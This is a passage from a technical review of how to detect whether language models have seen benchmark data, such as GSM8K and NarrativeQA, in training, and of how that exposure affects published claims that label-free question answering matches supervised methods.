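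Some of the low scores also look like failures to answer in the required form. On two news-sentiment datasets from 2021, where the baselines are 51% and 40%, GPT-J scored about 4% without worked examples. GPT-J's training data predates the datasets. LLaMA's training data was collected after them, but LLaMA scored only about 2%, so the timing of data collection evidently made no difference there.

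#### Getting models to produce training examples

Li and Flanigan also prompted models to write out training examples for each dataset. They counted any valid example of the task as a sign of possible exposure, even if it didn't match an item in the dataset. Successive GPT-3 models produced valid examples for more datasets: 3 of 16 for davinci-001, 7 for davinci-002, and 13 for both davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo. BoolQ was among the 13. Of the open models, only Vicuna, which was tuned on ChatGPT conversations, produced any valid examples.

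A model's ability to produce an example of a task is weak evidence that it saw the task's data in training, unless the example exactly matches one in the dataset, because a capable model may be able to invent one. GPT-3.5-turbo produced examples for NewsMet, which was released in 2023, although the model's training data ended in September 2021. Li and Flanigan suggest that such datasets may have leaked when their creators tried them on GPT-3 before release. That's possible, but it seems at least as likely that the model invented the examples.

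The test can also miss exposure to a task. Alpaca's tuning data contained eight examples of the film-review task SST-2, but Alpaca produced none when asked. On average, it scored 14.6 points higher on SST-2 than LLaMA, the model it was built from. Those eight examples may have helped, but Alpaca also gained 24.2 points on CREPE, even though the search of its tuning data found no examples of that task.

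The paper's most striking result depends partly on the extraction test. In 51 combinations of model and dataset, the dataset was released after the model's training data was collected and the model produced no examples of the task. Only one of these 51 scores was significantly above the baseline. But the test excluded five combinations, all involving the three most recent GPT-3 models. Three of the five were on the central-bank dataset, where those models scored between 54% and 64% against a baseline of 49%. If the models had invented their examples, the test removed some of the best evidence of zero-shot ability. Only four of the 51 combinations involve davinci-003 or GPT-3.5-turbo, so the result mostly describes weaker models and can't be extended to models released since.

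Li and Flanigan argue that instruction tuning in general doesn't explain the GPT-3 series' progress. Between davinci-001 and davinci-002, scores rose on datasets from before 2021 but fell on later ones, which suggests that the tuning was specific to the older datasets. However, the drop on later datasets depends on the prompt. Scores fell on five of the seven without worked examples but rose on five of the seven with them, so the newer model may just have needed to see the format.

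Li and Flanigan's remaining evidence comes from Spider, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. They counted how often each model reproduced a query exactly without being shown the names of the database's tables and fields. Models with more exact matches also answered more questions correctly, with a correlation of about 0.9. Exact matches are harder to explain without exposure than invented examples are, though better models might also guess more names correctly. Li and Flanigan acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement was due to exposure.

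A before-and-after comparison wouldn't work with NarrativeQA's existing questions, because the paper introducing the dataset appeared in 2018 and the earliest training-data cutoff among these 12 models is February 2019. Researchers would have to write new questions, preferably about new stories.

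## Tests for whether a model has seen a split, and what new test questions add

Comparisons between models can show that unequal training on a task is common, but a researcher planning a label-free experiment usually wants to know whether one particular model has seen the training split. If that model's training data are closed, the only evidence of this is what it writes and what probabilities it assigns to text. The researcher can instead write new test questions, which the model can't have memorised.

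### Asking for the rest of an item

Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, prompt a model to finish items from a dataset. For each split, the procedure is:

1. Draw ten items at random.
2. Give the model the beginning of each item, along with its label if it has one. The prompt names the dataset and the split, and asks for the rest exactly as it appears there.
3. Have GPT-4 compare each completion with the original and pick out exact and near-exact copies.
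4. Count the split as seen if there is at least one exact copy or two near-exact ones.

All ten items come from the same split, so this test can detect when a model has seen only the training split. In GPT-4, it flagged only the training splits of IMDB (film reviews) and RTE (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), only the test split of XSum (news summaries), and both splits tested for two other datasets. It also found near-copies of GSM8K's training problems, which is consistent with OpenAI's disclosure. Asking a model to complete truncated mathematics problems relies on the same idea.

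The verdicts matched those of two human experts for all 14 splits with GPT-4 and 13 of 14 with GPT-3.5. But the experts judged the same completions by the same counting rule, so the agreement shows that GPT-4 is good at recognising copies and gives little evidence of how often the verdict on the training data is right. Golchin and Surdeanu got better evidence by deliberately training GPT-3.5 on parts of three training splits, after which the test found an exact copy from each. However, those training texts included the dataset's title and the name of the split, which the prompt repeated. Examples rewritten as instructions, as in FLAN, might not carry such labels, and the prompt might then fail to get the model to reproduce the examples.

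These tests can also give false alarms. One item from WNLI, a dataset about what pronouns refer to, begins with a dog chasing a cat up a tree, where "it waited at the top". GPT-4 correctly continued with "The cat waited at the top." Golchin and Surdeanu count this as an exact match, but a model that had only read a description of WNLI could have replaced the pronoun and produced the same sentence. Long, distinctive completions are much better evidence that a model has seen the split.

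### The train-test gap

Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, measure how well a model predicts the original wording of a dataset. One of their measures is perplexity, which is lower when the model finds a text more predictable. For a text of t tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/t) × Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens))

Their other measure is n-gram accuracy. They choose five points in each item, have the model continue from each, and count how often the next n tokens, usually five, exactly match the item's text.

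A low perplexity might only mean that the items are easy. Xu and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT paraphrase every item three times and measured how much worse the model did on the paraphrases. With M for n-gram accuracy,

δ = (M on originals − M on paraphrases) / M on originals × 100%

train-test gap = δ for the training split − δ for the test split

For perplexity, the subtraction in the numerator is reversed. Subtracting the test split's δ removes most of the bias from ChatGPT's phrasing, because that phrasing affects both splits.

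In the table, the figures of 38.5 and 21.5 are rounded from an example in the paper, and the others are invented.

| What the model has seen | Training split: original, paraphrased | δ | Test split: original, paraphrased | δ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither split | 22.0, 20.9 | 5% | 22.0, 20.9 | 5% | 0 |
| Training split only | 38.5, 21.5 | 44% | 24.0, 21.6 | 10% | 34 |
| Both splits | 38.5, 21.5 | 44% | 38.5, 21.5 | 44% | 0 |

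The gap is meant to detect exposure to a training split, but a gap near zero can mean that the model has seen neither split or both. The δ values for each split help to tell these cases apart, since they are 5% in the first case and 44% in the second. No fixed threshold marks a high δ, because δ also depends on the model's size and how it was trained.

Among 31 models tested on GSM8K with sequences of five tokens, Qwen-7B had a gap of 35.5 points between the training and test splits, and Mistral-7B had a gap of 1.0. Aquila2-34B had a gap of 23 points, even though it had accidentally been exposed to the whole test split. A large positive gap therefore shows that a model is more familiar with the training split, but it doesn't rule out exposure to the test split.

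To check the method, Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on 1,000 items from a benchmark and compared δ for those items with δ for 1,000 items it had not trained on. The gap between the two sets was near zero before training and clearly positive afterwards. But δ also rose for the unseen items, so learning one part of a benchmark makes the original wording of the rest more predictable too, which narrows the gap that the test relies on.

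Reworded training data are harder to detect. Near the end of GSM8K's solutions, ChatGLM2 often predicted an answer in a different format from the dataset's, which suggests that its developers had trained it on a reformatted copy. Exact matching misses this, whereas perplexity can still partly detect it. Exact matching is more useful for checking single items. Qwen-1.8B predicted all five sequences correctly in 223 of GSM8K's training problems and 25 of MATH's test problems. Exact matching can therefore reveal exposure to both splits when the gap between them is near zero, if the model trained on the original wording.

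### Whether other examples help the model

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, introduced a test called CoDeC. It relies on the idea that an example from an unfamiliar dataset gives a model useful hints about style and vocabulary, while an example from a familiar one adds little and may disrupt what the model has memorised. For each item x, the researcher measures the average log-probability of its tokens, then measures it again with another item from the same dataset placed in front:

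Δ(x) = average log-probability with the example − average log-probability without it

The CoDeC score is the percentage of items for which Δ is negative. An item whose average falls from −1.0 to −1.2 counts toward the score, but one whose average rises from −2.0 to −1.7 doesn't, because the example has helped. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence, and anything between as ambiguous.

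On models with known training data, CoDeC separated datasets the models had trained on from unseen ones almost perfectly, but it doesn't show which split a model saw. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score was also high for MMLU questions it had not seen. So CoDeC can detect exposure to a training split, but a high score on the test split doesn't mean the model has seen the test items.

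CoDeC responds to a model's familiarity with a dataset's patterns. This is less of a defect than it sounds when comparing with supervised methods, because such familiarity is much of what a model learns from a training split. But a model can also gain it from related or synthetic data, so a high score doesn't prove that the model learned from the dataset's human labels.

The score also depends on the model. Larger models tend to score lower. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because its tuning for chat had made it worse at continuing ordinary text. Zawalski and colleagues recommend comparing several models on the same dataset, including one known not to have seen it.

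Another test, for multiple-choice datasets such as RACE, uses the order of the options. Ni, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need*, put the four options in all 24 possible orders and flag an item if the model assigns the highest probability to the published order. The test works one item at a time, so a researcher could apply it to either split. They trained LLaMA-2 7B on 500 MMLU items and tested it on those and 500 others. The test classified 71% of the items correctly after one pass over the training data and 91% after ten. The reported precision and recall imply that, after one pass, it flagged about 20% of the items not used in training, compared with the 4% expected if all orders were equally likely. Some of those items may have been in LLaMA-2's original training data, or the published order may simply be more natural, as when numbers go from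 smallest to largest.

### How often the tests are right

These tests have mostly been validated under favourable conditions. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tried three methods on 25 models under more realistic conditions, and only 201 of 335 evaluations (60%) gave the correct answer.

The three were CoDeC, LLM Dataset Inference and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference. LLM Dataset Inference compares a suspect set of items with a set the model is known not to have seen. It combines several weak signs of familiarity, such as perplexity, and tests whether the suspect set looks more familiar overall. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference creates an unseen set when none exists, by training a small generator on part of the dataset and using it to write new endings for other items.

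The table shows the number of correct verdicts on two groups of models with known training data. The Pythia models had trained on a large public corpus, the Pile, from which the researchers took samples of 2,000 documents. OLMo 2 had trained on GSM8K's training split, but not on its test split or on either split of MMLU or DROP. The last row, added here for comparison, is the score for answering "not trained" every time.

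| Method | Pythia | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 28 of 32 | 12 of 18 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 12 of 32 | 13 of 18 |
| CoDeC | 16 of 32 | 9 of 18 |
| Always "not trained" | 16 of 32 | 15 of 18 |

On OLMo 2, no method did better than always answering "not trained". (Three of the missing verdicts for Post-Hoc Dataset Inference are cases where GSM8K's test split was too small to run it.)

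Zarzecki and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. One is distribution shift, where the suspect set and the unseen set differ for reasons unrelated to training. LLM Dataset Inference correctly flagged GSM8K's training split in all three sizes of OLMo 2, but it also flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP, which the models had never seen. If a training split is easier than the test split, or worded differently, the method can flag it even when the model never trained on it. MMLU's auxiliary training set comes from other benchmarks, so any model would respond to it differently than to the test questions.

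The other cause is that benchmarks are far smaller than the corpora researchers developed these methods for. With 2,000 documents, the generator in Post-Hoc Dataset Inference wrote such poor endings that a simple classifier could usually tell them from real ones by the text alone. That difference hid any sign that the model under test was familiar with the real endings. When Zarzecki and colleagues repeated the test with endings from a generator trained on nearly the full data, the number of correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

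CoDeC failed for a different reason. It flagged both the training and test documents for every Pythia model, as expected of a method that responds to a dataset's style.

Negative results deserve as much caution as positive ones. LLM Dataset Inference failed to detect the training split of MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical exam questions, in all seven medical models tested. The same method flagged GSM8K's training split in other companies' models but not in Google's Gemma 3, and Zarzecki and colleagues inferred that Gemma 3 probably hadn't trained on it. Gemma 3 also had lower CoDeC scores, but the evidence is still weak, given how the methods performed on models with known training data.

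#### How many items a test needs

A negative result may also mean that the test was too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, give an approximate formula for the number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting exposure, with a 5% false-alarm rate:

n ≈ (2.49 / (α × e))²

Here α is the proportion of items the model has seen, and e is the difference between the average scores on seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation of scores on unseen items. If e is 0.2 and the model has seen the whole split, about 155 items are enough. If it has seen only a tenth of the split, about 15,500 are needed.

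This helps with detecting training splits, because a developer who uses one deliberately often uses most of it. Accidental leaks of a few test items are much harder to find. But the formula is only a rough guide. When the required number of items was small, the formula predicted it incorrectly in all nine experiments that met the paper's conditions for a fair test. Simulating the planned test gave safer estimates.

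Shihab and colleagues also added 200 SQuAD items to the training data of a small Pythia model, with four copies of each. Exact copies left the strongest trace, paraphrases a weaker one, and copies with shuffled words the weakest. When they added only the answers, the apparent signal was drift that also occurred in models trained without any SQuAD items. Palavalli and colleagues' experiments suggested that learning the form of the answers can account for much of a training split's benefit, so the part of a split that helps most may be hard to detect.

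### Familiar stories and unfamiliar questions

NarrativeQA's stories make it harder to test whether a model has seen the dataset's questions. The dataset contains 783 books and 789 film scripts, according to *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* (2021). Its public-domain books and Wikipedia summaries are common training text. *Speak, Memory* (2023) found that OpenAI's models had memorized books in proportion to their popularity on the web, including many published before 1928. A model may therefore have seen the stories and summaries many times without having seen any of the questions.

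OpenAI ran into this problem when it tested its book summaries on NarrativeQA. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) reports that GPT-3, given a few worked examples but no summaries, matched or beat the best published results on every metric except ROUGE-L, where it came very close. GPT-3 may have remembered the books, the Wikipedia summaries, or the questions and answers, and the result doesn't distinguish between these. The worked examples would also have shown it what the answers should look like.

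A test for exposure to NarrativeQA's questions should therefore ignore the passages. For models trained on the Pile, which includes many Project Gutenberg books, one of the highest CoDeC scores for an unseen dataset came from *Colonial Memories*, a Gutenberg book that was not in the training data. A high score on NarrativeQA's stories would thus be nearly meaningless. A high score on its questions would be stronger evidence of exposure, especially if a model known not to have seen the dataset scored much lower.

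The guided prompt has a related weakness. A model that has learned the plot of *Ghostbusters II* could easily complete "How is Oscar related to" with "Dana", and also supply "her son", without having seen the dataset. Reproducing an odd phrase or a mistake from the dataset would be better evidence, and Bonomo and colleagues' cleaned version would help find such mistakes. A researcher could also have someone write new questions about the same stories. If the model completes the published questions much more accurately than the new ones, knowledge of the plot is unlikely to explain the difference.

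The train-test gap looks like the most promising of the three. A paraphrased question is still about the same story, so knowing the plot should help the model about equally with both versions. The main difficulty is that answers average fewer than five tokens, so each gives a very noisy estimate of perplexity and is often too short to contain a five-token sequence. The researcher would have to score the question and answer together. Questions about the same story are also related, which reduces the effective sample size. In the worst case, where each of the 1,102 training stories counts as one observation, Shihab and colleagues' formula implies that with e at 0.2 the test would reliably detect exposure only if the model had seen more than about 37% of the stories.

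It would be sensible to try the chosen test on a copy of the model fine-tuned on NarrativeQA's training split. If the test can't detect exposure there, a negative result for the original model is very weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the split.

### Why proof of exposure doesn't measure its effect

Reproducing a long training question word for word proves that a model has seen that question, but doesn't show how many points the training split added to its score. The other tests don't measure this either. A train-test gap of 34 points is a difference in how predictable the wording is, and can't be converted into points of F1. A p-value gets smaller as the researcher tests more items, even if the benefit to the model stays the same.

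Training on a benchmark's training split can also have very different effects on different benchmarks. A perfect detector would flag both NarrativeQA and MCTest for UnifiedQA, but only NarrativeQA's training split raised the model's score on the corresponding test.

Outside researchers usually can't retrain the model without the split, so the most they can do with a positive test is treat it as a reason to choose another base model. A negative test is a weaker reason to keep the one they have.

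### GSM1k, a new version of an old test

New questions avoid the problem of detection, at least for memorised answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that Scale AI had people write in the style of GSM8K. For each new problem, the writers saw three GSM8K problems and had to match a given number of solution steps. They had no help from language models.

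If the new GSM1k problems were harder than those in GSM8K, scores would fall even without memorisation, so Zhang and colleagues compared the two sets in several ways. People shown four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 GSM1k problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems. Two models whose training data predate GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

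Some models did worse on the new problems, with accuracy up to 8% lower. The Phi and Mistral families showed this pattern at almost every size. The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop.

It's easy to read too much into the absence of a drop. A rough way to see why is to split each score into parts:

score on old questions = general ability + benefit of task training + benefit of memorised answers

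score on new questions = general ability + benefit of task training − any extra difficulty

Subtracting a model's score on the new questions from its score on the original test leaves only the benefit of memorised answers and any difference in difficulty. The benefit of task training cancels out, because the new questions have the same format and need the same skills. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on part of GSM8K's training set, yet its models showed hardly any drop on GSM1k. The comparison therefore does not detect task training, the kind of exposure that most affects claims about label-free methods.

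Task training can also matter much more than the drop from GSM8K to GSM1k suggests. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparison, it accounted for most of the newer models' 19-point lead on GSM8K. The two studies used different models, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but the GSM1k comparison would not have shown the benefit of task training, however large it was.

Even the drops that did occur aren't a reliable measure of memorisation. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's test questions tended to drop further, but the relationship was modest. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL was heavily overfitted but didn't assign the questions especially high probability. The Llemma models did, and their open training data included a few GSM8K examples, but their drops were minimal. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drops may also occur because developers collected training data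 similar to the benchmark, or chose the final version of a model by its benchmark score.

### New questions about new stories

Writing new questions about NarrativeQA's existing stories would remove memorised question-answer pairs, but models would still have learned many of the plots in training. *NovelQA* (2024) has this limitation, since 1,640 of its 2,305 questions are about novels in the public domain. *SagaScale* (2026) also uses well-known novels, but filters out questions that models might answer from memory.

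Changing the names in a familiar book doesn't reliably disguise it. In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels in which another benchmark had replaced the main names. The model recognised the originals and identified the changes. Their own benchmark, NoCha, instead uses 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. Readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about these books, with one true and one false claim in each pair. A model gets credit only if it judges both claims correctly, so random guessing scores 25%. The researchers keep most of the dataset private so that developers can't train on it.

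NoCha cost $3,330, or a little over $3 a pair. The price was low partly because the writers had already read the books. At that price, the 1,700 questions needed for the equivalence test described earlier would cost under $6,000, which many research groups could afford. The questions would go out of date, though, as developers trained new models on more recent books.

A model's training data may include text from a book published after the training cutoff. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) examined five technical books published after GPT-4o's cutoff and found that draft chapters of two had been available earlier. Excerpts, advance reviews or earlier versions of novels may also have appeared online before publication.

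New books may differ from old ones in style as well as familiarity. Comparing books by the same author can limit the difference in style. For its tests of verbatim memorisation, *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) paired books that Llama 3.1 had trained on with later ones by the same writers, such as Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* (2003) and *The Secret of Secrets* (2025). A NarrativeQA-style test could use similar pairs to estimate how much models gain from knowing the plot.

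None of this removes the benefit of having trained on NarrativeQA's training split. The test stories don't appear in that split, so a model trained on it mostly gains practice at answering such questions. The model would probably keep most of that advantage on new questions about new novels, written and scored in the same way, and a self-supervised method applied to that model would still look nearly equal to the supervised baseline.

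Changing the format can remove some of the advantage. Knowing that NarrativeQA's answers are short does not help a model judge NoCha's true-or-false claims, although the model may have been trained on similar judgements in other datasets. But a new format creates a new task, so the supervised baseline would need new labelled examples, and the result would no longer be good evidence of performance on the original benchmark.

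### Invented documents

A model can't already know the plot of a newly invented story. For *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o made up events, wrote documents about them in five styles, such as news articles and blog posts, and then wrote questions and answers. To check that the questions depended on the documents, the researchers had GPT-4o answer them with and without the relevant document. Their multiple-choice experiments used only questions that GPT-4o couldn't answer without the document.

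Kirchenbauer and colleagues built the dataset to study how models memorise facts. They trained models on a mixture of 5% invented documents and 95% ordinary web text, and accuracy on the questions rose. But some results suggested that the models might be relying on general patterns in the invented documents rather than the facts in them. So even when every fact is new, a higher score after training doesn't show that a model has learned those facts.

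One version of the dataset splits the documents by event, which could help separate these effects. It uses two-thirds of the events for training and the rest for validation, much as NarrativeQA keeps its stories apart. If training on some events improves answers about the others, the improvement can't come from knowing the relevant facts.

Even when the documents are invented, the question format is still familiar. FictionalQA's questions resemble the trivia questions in many public training splits, so a model could have been trained on this format before GPT-4o made up the events. A researcher could instead invent an answer convention that no public dataset uses. But that would bias the comparison in favour of labels, because supervised training would teach the arbitrary convention and a label-free method would have no way to discover it.

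## Claims of parity on NarrativeQA and other reading-comprehension datasets

A reader usually has to judge a published claim of parity from the paper itself. The relevant facts are the base model, the component that writes the answers, whether either had trained on the dataset's training split, the supervised baseline, and the setting and metric. Researchers rarely claim parity outright. They more often call a system "competitive" with supervised ones, "on par" with them or "state of the art".

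### Early claims on CoQA and SQuAD

One of the first such claims, and one of the cleanest, comes from Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-2 passages and questions from CoQA without fine-tuning it on the dataset's 127,000 or more training examples. GPT-2 wrote its own answers and reached an F1 of 55, matching or beating three of four baseline systems. It can't have learned from CoQA's training split, because CoQA came out in August 2018 and the web pages GPT-2 trained on came from links posted before 2018.

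The result still falls short of parity with supervised training, since the fourth baseline scored higher. GPT-2 also got some help from the prompt, because CoQA's questions form a conversation and the earlier questions and answers show roughly what an answer should look like.

Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020), in *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, claimed that an unsupervised system was on par with a supervised one. They gave BERT a sentence with a missing word and a Wikipedia paragraph found by a search program, and had it fill in the word. The supervised baseline was DrQA, which pairs the same search program with a reading component trained on SQuAD. BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia, the source of SQuAD's passages, but not SQuAD's questions and answers.

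On 305 SQuAD questions rewritten as fill-in-the-blank sentences, BERT scored 17.4% without the paragraph and 34.3% with it, while DrQA scored 37.5%. If the two systems' errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for BERT's score minus DrQA's runs from about −11 to +4 points, so the test was too small to establish parity. BERT leads in the overall average, 42.8% to 27.2%, but SQuAD has only one forty-fifth of the weight in that average. Most of the weight is on T-REx, a collection of facts that DrQA's reading component had not trained on.

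The format also favoured BERT, which had learned to fill gaps during pretraining. DrQA needed the sentences turned back into questions, and the researchers limited it to single-token answers. So a test can favour the label-free system even when that system has never seen the training split.

### What supervised systems score on NarrativeQA

Scores differ so much between NarrativeQA's two settings that a result means little unless you know which setting it comes from. Mou, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Frustratingly Hard Evidence Retrieval for QA Over Books*, fine-tuned two kinds of reader (the component that produces the answer) and tested both in each setting. For full stories, a search program and a trained ranking model first selected passages from the book. The scores are ROUGE-L on the test split.

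| Reader | Summary setting | Full-story setting |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, which copies a span of the text | 52.0 | 15.5 |
| GPT-2, which writes its own answer | 35.7 | 22.4 |

BERT is 16 points ahead on summaries and 7 points behind on full stories. A label-free system that scored 40 on summaries would look far better than either full-story system, but it would be well behind BERT's score on summaries.

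Supervised scores in the full-story setting rose from 14.0 in the original evaluation to 22.4 for Mou and colleagues' system. *Narrative Question Answering with Cutting-Edge Open-Domain QA Techniques* then reported 29.2 and described it as about 7 points above the published state of the art. Izacard and Grave had already reached 32.0 in 2020, so even specialists could miss the strongest baseline.

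A model can earn much of a full-story score without reading the story. In the same paper, a BART model fine-tuned on NarrativeQA but given no passages scored 16.8, more than half the best system's score with passages. Finding the right passages was a major difficulty. Adding the correct answer to the search query, which no real system could do, raised the score to 39.3.

Mou and colleagues' examples show that the scoring problems described earlier also affect real answers. Asked how Morgan is related to Wyatt, their GPT-2 reader answered "Brother". The reference answers are "Morgan is Wyatt's brother" and "Brothers", so this correct answer gets a ROUGE-L of 0.40 when precision and recall are weighted equally. Asked how Carl makes his house fly, the GPT-2 reader invented a man with a parachute climbing the side of a dirigible. One reference is "He attaches thousands of helium balloons to it",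 and the wrong answer scores 0.20 because it shares the words "he" and "to". The other reference is "Balloons", so a model that had learned to answer in one word could have scored 1.

### Book summaries read by UnifiedQA

For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise sections of a book, then to summarise those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. The model was trained on summaries people wrote and on their choices between pairs of summaries. The method is therefore not self-supervised, but none of its labels were answers to NarrativeQA's questions.

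The researchers tested the summaries by giving them to a 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA model to answer NarrativeQA's full-story questions. They described using "a trained UnifiedQA model" in "a zero-shot manner", but their account of the experiment doesn't list the model's training data. Khashabi and colleagues report that this data included NarrativeQA, so the model was not strictly zero-shot on that dataset.

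OpenAI's researchers called the results "competitive". The main system scored 21.0 in ROUGE-L, against Izacard and Grave's 32.0, but it was close in METEOR, another overlap metric, at 10.5 against 11.1. OpenAI amended its original claim about NarrativeQA after learning of earlier, better results, according to a footnote in its announcement of the work, *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021).

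The researchers' main defence is that they were testing the summaries and used the same reader for every set. This is a good argument for comparisons between summarisers. With UnifiedQA as the reader, summaries from the 175-billion-parameter model scored 21.0 and those from the 6-billion-parameter model scored 17.0, a difference that the reader's exposure to the benchmark can't easily explain. The researchers also ran the reader with empty summaries to set a floor and with Wikipedia's summaries to set a ceiling.

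The defence doesn't cover the comparison with supervised systems, because both sides had trained on NarrativeQA's labels. The result shows that a supervised reader can get useful information from summaries by a model that was not trained to answer questions. Smaller UnifiedQA readers did substantially worse with the same summaries, and the researchers concluded that the reader's quality was a primary bottleneck.

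Famous books are a separate problem, because the summariser may have learned their plots during training. When the researchers replaced many of the names in a Harry Potter book, including Voldemort's, the model still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort". For their human evaluation, they avoided this problem by using 40 popular books published in 2020, after the model's training data was collected. NarrativeQA has a fixed set of older stories, so the same solution isn't available there. GPT-3's near-record score without any summaries, described earlier, may partly reflect plots it learned during training.

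### RAPTOR's state-of-the-art claim

*RAPTOR* (Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues, 2024) also used UnifiedQA, but to test a search method. The method cuts a book into chunks of about 100 tokens and groups them by meaning. GPT-3.5 Turbo summarises each group, and the process repeats on the summaries. For each question, the system searches the original chunks and all the summaries together. In the NarrativeQA experiments, a 3-billion-parameter UnifiedQA model read about 400 tokens of the results and wrote the answer.

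Sarthi and colleagues claimed a new state of the art in METEOR. They did not call the result zero-shot, and they introduced UnifiedQA as a publicly available reader without mentioning that it had been trained on NarrativeQA. In the table, BM25 is a standard keyword search, and DPR is a search method based on a neural network.

| System | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| Izacard and Grave, supervised | 32.0 | 11.1 |
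| OpenAI's book summaries, UnifiedQA reader | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| BM25, UnifiedQA reader | 23.5 | 14.0 |
| DPR, UnifiedQA reader | 29.6 | 18.4 |
| RAPTOR, UnifiedQA reader | 30.8 | 19.1 |

RAPTOR doesn't hold the record in ROUGE-L, and it trails Izacard and Grave in both versions of BLEU. Plain keyword search with the same reader also beats the earlier METEOR record by almost 3 points, so RAPTOR's METEOR record can't be due mainly to its tree of summaries.

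The scoring may be partly responsible. Sarthi and colleagues changed how their evaluation script splits text into words for METEOR, and they don't report rescoring the older systems' answers with the new script. The system using OpenAI's summaries and the BM25 system both had a UnifiedQA reader of the same size. Their ROUGE-L scores are only 2 points apart, but the BM25 system is more than 3 points ahead in METEOR. A more generous script would produce this pattern, but differences in the answers could too.

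The controlled comparisons are much stronger evidence for the search method. With the same reader and amount of context, RAPTOR raised ROUGE-L by 4.4 points over BM25 alone, 1.4 over DPR and 1.6 over a third search method, SBERT. It also raised SBERT's accuracy on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on long articles, from 54.9% to 56.6%. QuALITY isn't among UnifiedQA's eight training datasets, so the benefit doesn't depend on the reader having trained on the test's own training split. These comparisons support the claim that RAPTOR finds better passages, but they don't show how much labels help.

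RAPTOR with GPT-4 as the reader scored 82.6% on QuALITY's test set. The best earlier system, which used the much smaller DeBERTaV3-large, scored 62.3%. The test answers are private, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-4 could have been trained on the public training split, but it was also a far more capable model. Fine-tuning GPT-4 on QuALITY would have provided the missing supervised baseline.

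Old results can remain in use as baselines for years. *DTCRS* (2026), which builds on the same kind of summary tree as RAPTOR, lists four "state-of-the-art methods" for NarrativeQA: BiDAF, BM25 with BERT, OpenAI's book summaries, and Izacard and Grave's system. These are the four earlier systems in RAPTOR's table, and the newest dates from 2021.

### Learning a book without labelled questions

More recently, researchers have trained models on the documents themselves, which is closer to self-supervision. In *Training Plug-and-Play Knowledge Modules with Deep Context Distillation*, Caccia, Ansell and colleagues (2025) trained a small set of extra parameters, called a knowledge module, for each document. With the module attached, the model should answer questions about a book as if it had the book in its prompt.

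The training uses two copies of the base model. The "teacher" has part of the document in its prompt, while the "student" has only the module. Both process text about the document that the base model wrote itself, such as summaries and question-answer pairs. Training adjusts the module to minimise

loss = KL(teacher's predictions ‖ student's predictions) + Σ |teacher's activations − student's activations| / |teacher's activations|

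The first term measures how much the two copies' predictions for the next token differ. The second sums the differences between their internal activations, layer by layer. The loss doesn't use any human-written questions or answers.

Caccia and colleagues also trained a module on the labelled questions from the dataset's training documents. Each base model can be used with this module, a knowledge module, both, or neither, which gives four versions. The table shows results without the document in the prompt. NarrativeQA scores are ROUGE-L, and QuALITY scores are accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. The last two rows, added here, apply the gap-recovered formula to two different supervised baselines.

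| | NarrativeQA, Phi-3 3B | NarrativeQA, Llama 3.1 8B | QuALITY, Phi-3 3B | QuALITY, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.1 | 12.5 | 26.6 | 27.8 |
| Document training only | 25.8 | 27.3 | 34.0 | 39.0 |
| Labels only | 19.6 | 20.9 | 39.4 | 39.3 |
| Document training and labels | 34.8 | 33.8 | 45.0 | 59.1 |
| Gap recovered, baseline with labels only | 183% | 176% | 58% | 97% |
| Gap recovered, baseline with both | 60% | 69% | 40% | 36% |

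With Llama on QuALITY, the label-free method recovers 97% of the gap or 36%, depending on the baseline. The lower figure is the better answer to whether labels are necessary. The label-free version has learned the contents of the test document, so a fair supervised baseline needs the same access. The labels-only version has to answer questions about a document it hasn't read. (Caccia and colleagues don't claim parity. They claim that their method beats other ways of training on documents, and the table of results supports that.)

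The labels-only row is further evidence of what a training split teaches. On NarrativeQA, training on labelled questions about other stories raised the scores by 7.5 and 8.4 points, although the model had no access to the test stories. It must have learned the form of the answers, or how to make better use of plots it already remembered. On QuALITY, training on the labels raised both models from near chance to 39%, so the wording of the questions and options must reveal some of the answers.

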